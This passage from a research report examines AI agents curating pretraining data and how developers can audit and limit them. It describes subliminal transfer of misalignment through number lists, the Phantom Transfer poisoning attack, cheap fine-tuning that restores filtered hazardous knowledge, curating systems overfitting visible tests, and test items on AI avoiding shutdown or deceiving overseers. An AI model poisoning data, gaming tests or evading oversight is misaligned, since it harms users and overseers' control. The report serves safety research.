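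Design is likely to pass to models before the choice of pool, because people can test a filter on stored text and discard it if it fails. It should pass first in midtraining and specialised data, where the datasets are smaller and trials can start from a partly trained model. Acceptance will probably follow several years later, because a developer can get most of the benefit of automated design while a person still approves the corpus. Removing that person saves little money compared with the cost of a failed run.

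Choosing the goal will probably be the last decision to pass to models, if it passes at all. Agents can already identify subjects in which a model is weak, but which weaknesses matter depends on what a company wants to sell and what it is willing to release. There is about a one in twenty chance that models will make all five decisions for a leading developer's main pretraining run by the end of 2030.

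Companies could reach any of these points without announcing it, so the last column relies on events that would probably become public.

| Decision | Author's own judgement | Rough dates | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the procedure | Models score or rewrite nearly all the web text that enters large corpora. | Already true at several developers, and standard by 2027 | In 2028, two or more leading developers report using web text that no model has scored or rewritten. |
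| Designing the procedure | Agents write and test most filters, prompts and mixtures, and people review the results. | 2027–2028 for midtraining and specialised data, 2028–2030 for general web text | At the end of 2030, detailed reports still describe people designing the main filters, or corpora designed by people still win matched tests with large models. |
| Setting the candidate pool | Agents find and add specialised sources within limits that people set. People still choose the bulk of the pool. | 2027–2029 for specialised sources, after 2030 for the bulk | No developer reports using sources found by agents by the end of 2029, or one pretrains a large model mainly on such sources before 2030. |
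| Accepting the result | Programs reject most poor candidates. A person approves the final corpus, relying increasingly on summaries and flagged samples. | Final approval passes to models in 2030–2035 | A developer begins a large pretraining run before 2030 on a corpus that no person has approved, or all leading developers still require human approval at the end of 2035. |
| Setting the goal | Agents routinely propose gaps to fill. People choose the overall aims and the tests that represent them. | Routine proposals in 2027–2029, overall aims after 2035 if at all | A developer reports before 2035 that an agent set the aims of a main pretraining run without human approval. |

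## Finding out what a model was taught

If agents design corpora and people still approve them, those people need a way to learn what is in millions of documents that nobody chose by hand. The developer can best find this out because it has the curating system, the candidate pool, the corpus and the trained model. Even so, some questions take a great deal of compute to answer, and some of what a corpus teaches may not be visible from reading its text.

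### Reading the curating system

A short program is the easiest kind of curating system to read. The rule that achieved the best bits per byte in Weco AI's search takes 13 lines of pseudocode, and a programmer can see fairly quickly that it favours varied wording and documents of typical length. But the version Meng and colleagues print relies heavily on random draws, so the rule alone does not determine which documents enter the corpus.

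Running the same 13 lines of code again with a different random seed would produce a corpus in which about 94% to 97% of the documents are different. Each run draws only about 33.5 million candidates, or 6.1% of the pool, so on average at most 6.1% of the first corpus can reappear in the second. The average overlap is at least 2.6%, the share of the pool that each run selects. The difference hardly matters for common kinds of text, because their proportions will be nearly the same. But for a rare kind, such as pages that repeat one particular medical myth, nobody can tell from the code whether the corpus contains any.

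Cleaning prompts are written in plain language, so even people who cannot program can read them. Under one prompt that Mi and colleagues publish, the cleaning model should replace an institution's name with a neutral phrase, such as "multiple academic centers", when the name is essential to a medical text. A reader can see that this could turn a study at one hospital into a study at several, but cannot tell from the prompt how often that happened, because the cleaning model decides when a name is essential. A different model might also apply the same prompt differently.

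DataRater's scoring network consists of 50 million numbers, with no written criteria to read, so a developer can only study how it scores things. Calian and colleagues plotted its scores for different parts of the Pile and printed sample texts beside their scores. In a controlled test, they also corrupted a known fraction of the tokens in each sequence, and the weights DataRater learned to assign closely tracked that fraction. A developer could test other properties similarly, for instance by changing only the dialect of a page and comparing the two scores. Such tests reveal only the biases that someone thinks to look for. However, a fixed network with a fixed cutoff always treats the same page the same way, so the developer can check its decision on any document by running it again.

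### The records worth keeping

None of these systems fully reveals its own output, so the developer needs a manifest, a record of which documents entered the corpus, where they came from and what was done to them. The core of the manifest is the list of documents, which takes little space. Weco AI's rule already returns a list of document numbers, and 14.4 million numbers at four bytes each take up 57 megabytes. Anyone with that list and the original pool can rebuild the corpus exactly. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint for each of Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web pages would take about 100 gigabytes.

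When a model rewrites documents, the developer should keep the original and the new version together. In one of Mi and colleagues' published examples, the source is a web page headed "2 Answers", on which two people solve the same calculus problem. The first correctly finds that the function peaks at x = 1/√(2n+1). The second drops a factor of 2 from the derivative and gets 1/√(n+1). The model deleted the heading and rewrote both solutions in formal prose, but kept the error, in line with its instructions not to alter the mathematics. The cleaned page reads as one document that contradicts itself, and a developer would need the original to see that the two solutions came from different people.

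Summary statistics are a poor substitute for the texts themselves. After cleaning their corpus, Mi and colleagues found that documents shared 21.7% fewer two-word sequences with one another and that the average distance between their meanings had changed by only 0.15%. They concluded that cleaning had preserved diversity, but none of their measures could detect a change in tone, such as the apparent loss of informal writing.

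The manifest should also identify the exact code, random seed, prompt and model version behind each step. In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues file the records of every attempt, including the failures, under an identifier for that version of the code. Records of failures can explain a corpus better than the final script does. In one session, the agent tried adding 500 conversations without images and discarded the idea when the average score came out at 32.06, compared with 33.06 for its first policy. The final policy shows only that such conversations are missing, while the log shows that the evidence against them was a single training run, which a developer who later needs them might want to repeat.

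Rejected attempts also show how extensively a system searched, and therefore how much of the best attempt's score may be due to luck. Weco AI's six searches produced 1,200 rules. At a few kilobytes each, they would all take up less space than the manifest.

### What a random sample can show

The obvious next step is to read some of the corpus. If documents of a certain kind make up a share p of it, the chance of seeing at least one in n random draws is

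1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately n = 3/p. A kind of document that makes up 1% of the corpus requires about 300 draws, and one that makes up a millionth of it requires about three million. In Weco AI's corpus of 14.4 million documents, a millionth is about 14 documents. A person who spent one minute on each of the three million draws would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years.

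By the same formula, a reviewer who reads 500 documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that any given problem affects less than 0.6% of the corpus. The problem could still affect up to 86,000 documents, so a leaked test could easily go unnoticed. If the corpus contained all 448 GPQA questions, each in its own document, the reviewer would have to sample about 96,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing one.

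Searching for a known string avoids this problem, because a computer can check every document. For anything harder to specify, the reviewer can sample where trouble is most likely, such as pages that the cleaner changed heavily or that barely passed a filter. If a classifier could narrow the search to 1% of the corpus without losing any of the 14 documents, they would make up one in 10,000 of the documents there. The reviewer would then need about 30,000 draws, which is a hundredth of the original number but still a lot to read.

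### Having a model read everything

A language model can read the whole corpus, and for a large training run the compute this takes is acceptable. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token. A model that uses five billion parameters at a time would need about 2.4 × 10²³ operations to read the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection used for Beam, which is 7% of the compute for Beam's pretraining.

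False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the reading model catches 90% of the bad documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. In a corpus of 14.4 million documents with 14 bad ones, it would flag about 13 bad documents and 14,400 good ones. People would have to read more than a thousand flagged documents to find each bad one, or pass them to a second model.

The choice of model to do the reading also matters. If a curating system lets through 10% of a certain kind of bad document and an independent reader misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. If the reader misses everything the curator missed, all 10% remain. In practice the overlap will be between these two cases, but it could be large when both models come from one developer and learned from similar data.

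Current experiments do little to avoid this. The models that wrote, applied and judged the prompts in DataEvolve all came from OpenAI. Kang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label the quality of each attempt, including those by agents running on Opus 4.7 itself. Meng and colleagues used the same model to classify 600 selection rules, 200 of which it had written. It is fairly safe to have a model with a stake in the answer sort code into defined categories, but much less safe to have it judge whether a page is misleading.

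A developer can measure a reader's miss rate by planting documents with known faults and counting how many the reader misses. If the reader finds only 60 of 100 planted falsehoods, its failure to find any in the rest of the corpus is weak evidence that there are none. This method tests only for faults that someone has thought of, so it makes sense to have people or models outside the curation team write the planted documents. The developer would then remove these documents before training.

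### Tracing an answer back to matching text

When a model produces a false or strange statement, its developer often wants to know which training documents led to it. Tracing a model's output back to its training data is called attribution. The quickest method is to search the data for text that matches the output.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that searches the full training data of an Olmo model, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a prebuilt index that works like a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. All copies of a phrase sit next to one another in this list, so a search can find them by halving the list about 40 times. The tool finds the longest match starting at each token of the model's answer, keeps the matches with the least common wording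 and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 458 tokens takes 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk.

GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the top documents and 55.1% of the top five as relevant to the conversation. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A model may have learned a fact from many paraphrases rather than from the page that shares the answer's wording.

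Rewriting weakens the method further. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests it on code whose variables and functions have been renamed, and each new name interrupts a match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method, on a scale where a method gets 100 if it always ranks the true source first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

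A cleaned or rephrased corpus creates the same difficulty. If a model repeats DataEvolve's reworded advice about bathing in fresh water, the developer could match it to the cleaned page but would not find the phrase in the original crawl. If the manifest links the two versions, the developer can follow the link to see who first made the claim.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions can also work backwards from an answer, by estimating how much its loss would change without a particular training document. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

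I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is the training document, z′ is the answer, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If a small change to some parameter would badly damage performance on everything else, training cannot move that parameter far, so H⁻¹ gives that parameter less weight.

In a model with two parameters, an answer might have a gradient of (1, 1), document A a gradient of (2, 0) and document B a gradient of (0, 5). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 5. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter, including H lowers B's score to 0.5, so A ranks higher. H can therefore reverse the ranking, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, because with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries.

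Storing the gradients alone is difficult because, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out, each document's gradient is as large as the model. For a one-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, the gradients for 14.4 million documents would fill about 29 petabytes. Practical methods compress the gradients, approximate H and often score only a sample of the corpus, and each shortcut adds error.

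The formula also assumes that the model has settled at a minimum of its loss, which language models rarely do. Removing one document may change the model less than randomness between training runs does.

Tests of these methods give mixed results. In work summarised by Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues estimated influence in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary keyword search retrieved passages stating a fact better than TrackStar did, although TrackStar is an influence method built for large models. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow.

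In some of these apparent failures, the attribution method may have correctly found an influential document that doesn't state the fact. The most influential document for "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" could be a list of other countries' capitals that taught the model the sentence pattern. That list may help a developer understand why the model answers confidently, but deleting a false claim requires finding the page that makes it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes explanation as attribution's distinctive use, because the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

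### Training without a slice of the data

The more direct way to learn what effect some documents had is to train without them. The developer trains two proxy models from the same starting parameters, one on the whole corpus and one on the corpus without the suspect documents, and compares their behaviour. It helps to replace the removed documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus, so that both models train for equally long.

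Sindlinger and colleagues used this method to check influence estimates. For one test, they found every sentence in which a word such as "himself" or "herself" refers back to the subject, then trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another without those sentences. They counted only test examples where the full model preferred the correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", to a wrong one and the other model did not. They then checked whether influence methods identified the sentences that had evidently taught the skill. They repeated this for other constructions and for facts, with up to 5.6 billion training tokens. On average the influential examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact being tested, and the results varied with the influence method, model size and topic.

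Noise sets the price of a leave-out test. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation σ, and the developer trains k models with the slice and k without, the standard error of the difference is

σ √(2/k)

If σ is two percentage points, the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues found on most tasks, four runs of each kind give a standard error of 1.4 points. The developer needs 32 runs of each kind for a one-point effect to be twice the standard error. At AutoData's ten minutes per proxy, those 64 runs would take about 11 GPU-hours, which is practical for one suspect slice but not for every document. The effect of fourteen documents among millions would probably be undetectable with any reasonable number of runs, unless a test covered their exact content.

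A model may also learn the same thing from the data that remains after a slice is removed. In a 2024 experiment cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and their models still learned the pattern from related ones. So a leave-out test that finds no difference shows that the slice was unnecessary, but the model may still have learned from it. The test can also miss a slice's effect when it is run on a small proxy, which may not learn an ability that the same slice would teach a large model.

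These methods work best in sequence. Text matching or influence estimates can point to a suspect source, the manifest can identify everything from that source, and retraining without that data can show whether the model changes.

### Traits that readers cannot see in the text

Inspecting content assumes that what a document teaches is visible in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

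Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The language models that the researchers tested could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

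The number lists generally passed on the trait only when the student had the same base model as the model that generated them. The main exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers explain by a common starting point.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's output on some input, which can be about anything. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ_T. One gradient step that brings the student's output closer changes its parameters by Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T, where α is the step size, so

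Δ_S · Δ_T = α ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step can never point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the models start from different parameters, their matrices differ and this is no longer guaranteed. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, also for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and trains the student only on the tokens the teacher happened to produce, so the proof only partly explains the experiments.

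Follow-up results differ on how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced it largely to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the idea into a deliberate attack on more ordinary fine-tuning data. The attack worked across different models and survived even when another model paraphrased every example.

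Selecting from existing data may be enough to teach a model hidden traits. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues used a model's probabilities to choose examples from an existing set of preference data, which shows models a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Models trained on the chosen examples took on particular preferences or personas that the examples did not visibly express, and this worked across different types of model. A curating system that only keeps or drops documents could in principle have the same effect, although the researchers deliberately searched for such subsets and a normal quality filter does not.

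All these language model experiments further trained existing models on small, uniform datasets. A new model starts pretraining from its own random parameters and learns from text by millions of human writers, so the original effect should be much weaker there, if it occurs at all. The risk seems greatest in midtraining, when the model is already partly trained and a closely related model may write much of the text.

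A developer therefore cannot clear model-written text by reading it, however carefully. The manifest should record which model wrote, rewrote or selected each document, and which base model it was built from. With this information, the developer can have an unrelated model answer the same prompts, train one proxy model on each version of the text and compare their behaviour. For midtraining, both proxies should start from the checkpoint that the real run will use, because the effect may depend on a shared origin that a fresh small model would lack. The developer still has to decide which behaviours to compare, and this check will also miss any trait that nobody tests for.

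## Setting limits on what a curating system may do

A developer cannot inspect everything a model might learn from a corpus, but can decide in advance what the curating system may do. The order of these decisions matters because later ones can rarely correct mistakes made in earlier ones. For example, an acceptance test cannot recover text that never entered the candidate pool.

### Choosing the goal

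A curating system raises the score it is given. If that score combines a model's results on k tests, the system looks for the corpus D with the highest value of

S(D) = w₁a₁(D) + w₂a₂(D) + … + w_k a_k(D)

where each a is the result on one test and each w is its weight. A document that helps only with an untested skill adds nothing to this sum. It therefore loses its place to any document that raises one of the tests slightly.

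The Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected data for an explicit target. The researchers took more than 14,000 training questions from ten benchmarks and ranked a sample of ten million documents by similarity to each question. A document's score was its best rank for any question, and the researchers used a small classifier to extend the scores to the rest of the pool. Even a good sonnet would have scored badly if it resembled none of the questions.

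This method matched DCLM's quality filter on the ten benchmarks with less than half the compute, but it did not have the same advantage on other tests. When the researchers targeted 39 different benchmarks, the model still equalled or beat the standard filters on the original ten, so a broad target sacrifices less performance than one might expect. A developer can also set minimum scores on tests outside the target and reject any corpus that misses one, although this protects only skills that someone has thought to test.

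A score can also reward something nobody intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes a quality classifier that learned to score documents partly by their length. Removing the long documents from its set of good examples did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages.

A filter can also favour leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to train French and English models, planted benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions near the top. If a developer kept only the top 5% of documents by that ranking, almost all the questions would remain, and they would make up about 20 times as large a share of the training data. Developers should therefore remove test questions before scoring anything.

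### Fixing the candidate pool

Developers make some choices about the pool before any agent starts work, and often treat them as technicalities. One is the choice of extractor, the program that separates a web page's text from its code. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same crawl and put the results through the same DCLM filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor, so the choice of extractor would determine whether the other 61% entered the corpus.

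Standard tests showed little difference between the extractors. In single runs at one billion parameters, models scored 28.5 with an extractor called resiliparse, 29.6 with trafilatura and 29.3 with jusText. Over three runs each, the first two averaged 28.3 and 28.6, a difference well within the noise. But the extractors treat tables very differently. JusText usually deletes them, and trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. When Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture that drew 20% of its text from pages containing tables, the scores on questions about tables were 11.9 with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. An agent that chose an extractor by the single runs would have picked trafilatura, and its model would have lost most of the ability to answer questions about tables.

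Later curation cannot undo such a choice. Nemotron-CC, the source of DataEvolve's academic pages, used jusText, so many of the tables in those pages were probably lost before any model wrote a cleaning prompt. A developer should keep the original pages so that someone can extract them again. Combining the output of all three extractors yielded up to 71% more tokens (58% after another round of deduplication) with no loss on standard tests. However, better extraction could also bring in more harmful or copyrighted text, according to the study as reported in The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table*.

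A fixed pool of pages firmly limits a system that only selects, because the system can't choose a page outside the pool. It limits a system that rewrites or generates text less firmly, because the model can add things it learned elsewhere. Any exclusion filter should therefore run again on the finished text.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Exclusions are the best-tested of these limits. In the most thorough public experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. To filter the training data, a program first searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checks the rest, and those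 it flags as hazardous are removed. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they dropped the items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also measured the probability each model assigned to each answer when it could not compare the options. On this measure, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

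Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

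Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

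of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests.

The experiment also shows how a developer could choose the wrong filter. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful text on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check documents already flagged by a smaller, fine-tuned classifier. The model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. An agent that chose filters by their scores on that test would have made the same mistake.

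### Removing passages instead of documents

A travel article may contain one sentence about the dose of a drug. Filtering by document keeps or drops the whole article, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their training loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for tokens the developer wants the model not to learn and 1 for all others. The model still reads the sentence about the dose but gets no training signal for predicting it. In a stricter version, a placeholder also hides the unwanted tokens.

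The researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. This measure favours the method somewhat, because the method acts directly on the loss, but the model also scored close to chance on two medical exams. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which answers the worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to discuss it.

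The effect of filtering grew with model size in text models, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models trained on proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from eight million to three billion parameters. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

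### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Fine-tuning the largest protein model on the missing viral sequences restored its performance for $47 to $79. That took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half a percent of the compute for pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for an attacker who had suitable text and knew how to train a model. Filtering is much harder to undo than other safeguards, but those are easy to undo. It should deter a casual user of a downloaded model more than a well-prepared one. The weakness matters less for a model that a company hosts itself, because outsiders cannot freely change the parameters.

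A developer can make filtered-out knowledge slower to recover. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. For a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. Pushing harder makes the model worse at predicting the text it is meant to learn, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

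A developer may also be able to store sensitive knowledge separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with a removable module for each of four sensitive subjects. When the model trains on virology, only the virology module changes. The developer can then delete any combination of modules, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. With this method, a developer could correct a mistaken exclusion without a new pretraining run.

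All these methods control the information stored in a model, but a user can still supply what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The models did less well after the addition of circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Because filtered models can use supplied text, a company that hosts its own model could give vetted researchers the missing information through a database that other users cannot search.

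Replacing dangerous text with false text is not a reliable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers late in training. This was not clearly better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

Published accounts of what is excluded from commercial models' training data give little detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data, and says that filters for individual harms will come later. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of the open model it released that year.

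### Text about AI shapes how a model behaves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. An experiment on text about AI suggests that the data a developer adds can affect a model's behaviour more than the data it removes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or described menacing machines, which made up over 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced difficult situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question described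 a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer.

| Share of misaligned choices | Questions that the artificial documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

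The second column is the fairer test because the artificial documents did not cover its questions. On those questions, adding bad examples made no difference, and adding good ones helped far more than removing discussion of AI did.

Most of the benefit survived further training. After identical fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Their questions are simple, and they trained each model only once, so the figures are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave over a long task.

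A curating system could cause such a change by accident. A filter that marks down fiction or forum posts would remove much of what people write about AI. Ordinary ability tests would hardly reveal it, since removing that text lowered the average score on seven of them from 49% to 48%.

Other researchers are changing this kind of text on purpose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of pretraining documents. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on descriptions of AI's users affects how much a model trusts and cooperates with others. If an agent selects or writes such text, it helps shape the next model's character, so a developer should approve changes to that text separately.

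### Deciding what to accept

A system can adapt to any test whose results it sees, so the final decision needs at least one test that the system can neither see nor edit. Curation-Bench's agents, for instance, could not change the contamination check. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent system for fine-tuning data in which, similarly, the agents that analyse the data cannot edit the shared pool, the current training set, the training recipe or the system's memory. This prevents them from changing the evidence, but an acceptance test must also be hidden, because reading the questions is enough to spoil it.

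Hidden tests also become less reliable if the system receives their results too often, because it then starts to select corpora that score well on them by chance, as it does with the visible tests. Running the hidden test only once, on the corpus that scored best on the visible tests, avoids this. A developer should therefore limit how many hidden results the system receives and replace the test after a few projects.

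People can approve changes to the rules even when there are too many documents to approve individually. A single change can have a large effect, as O'Brien and colleagues' two filters show. The stricter filter removed every midtraining document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, or 9.36% of documents. The milder one sent those documents to a classifier first and removed only 4.96%. Adding the classifier takes little code, but it readmits 4.4% of all midtraining documents. A reviewer would need that figure and a sample of the readmitted documents to judge the change.

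Approval matters most for changes to sources, exclusion lists, cut-offs and rewriting prompts, or to the model that applies them. For each proposed change, the system could report how many documents would enter or leave the corpus and in which subjects, with examples of those added and removed. Small adjustments within limits that people have already approved could go through automatically if someone periodically checks their combined effect. There is little direct evidence of how well reviewers would do this job, and a steady stream of proposals could lead them to approve changes out of habit.

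Approval also protects against misuse by the developer's own staff. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the filters developers use for safety can also suppress information. Someone could use a keyword list to remove text about a historical event, or a classifier to remove a viewpoint. If the filtered corpus is public, the omission can affect the models of other developers who don't know about it. A second team should therefore approve each exclusion, and the developer should record the reason.

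### When each model curates for the next

A preference too small to fail any one review can add up over several generations of models. Early research on this problem concerned model collapse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text that the previous version had written. The models got steadily worse and lost rare material first. Rare material disappears partly by chance. If one generation's output should contain three examples of a rare fact on average, there is about a 5% chance that it contains none, and later models then have nowhere to learn it. Keeping a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the decline.

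Developers do not normally throw away their human-written text between models. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error from noise grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's data joins the existing data, the error never exceeds

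1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its value in the first generation. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

Later work at larger scale also favours mixing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone, when plenty of data was available. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and artificial textbooks alone gave a higher loss in many subjects. However, these results cover only one generation and do not test what happens when the model also chooses which human text to keep.

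That choice could cause drift even if nobody trains on model-written text, because models tend to favour text like their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing had a stronger preference for it. DataEvolve's judge and cleaner are both OpenAI models, and Mi and colleagues did not test whether the judge favoured the cleaner's style.

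Suppose half of a pool is formal prose and a curating model keeps formal documents at 1.2 times the rate of informal ones. Formal prose then makes up 54.5% of the corpus. If each later model curates the previous model's corpus with the same preference, the ratio of formal to informal text after n generations is 1.2ⁿ. The formal share reaches 71% after five generations and 86% after ten. DataEvolve's apparent loss of informal language suggests that this example is plausible.

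If every model starts from the original pool, the share stays at 54.5% as long as the preference does not change. But a model that has read more formal prose may come to prefer it more strongly, so a developer should also compare each new corpus with the original pool rather than the previous corpus. A judge from another developer would help if its preferences differ, but they may not, because many models have learned from much the same web pages. Comparing style also would not reveal traits passed on through subliminal learning.

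New crawls are a poor substitute for the original pool because the web contains a growing amount of model-written text. Developers who want a fixed point of comparison should therefore keep their older crawls, including the pages that every filter so far has rejected.

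## Checking a developer's claims from outside

Regulators, publishers and customers usually cannot see whether a developer keeps to such limits. New laws in Europe and the United States entitle them to some information about training data, but very little about how a person or model chose it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an agent a set of Common Crawl snapshots. The agent tries 400 selection rules and keeps the one with the best test scores, and a language model then rewrites every selected page. The developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on the resulting 500 billion tokens. Nobody at the company has noticed that the rule removed nearly all forum posts, or that the rewriting prompt led the language model to soften many medical claims with the word "may".

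### The European summary of training content

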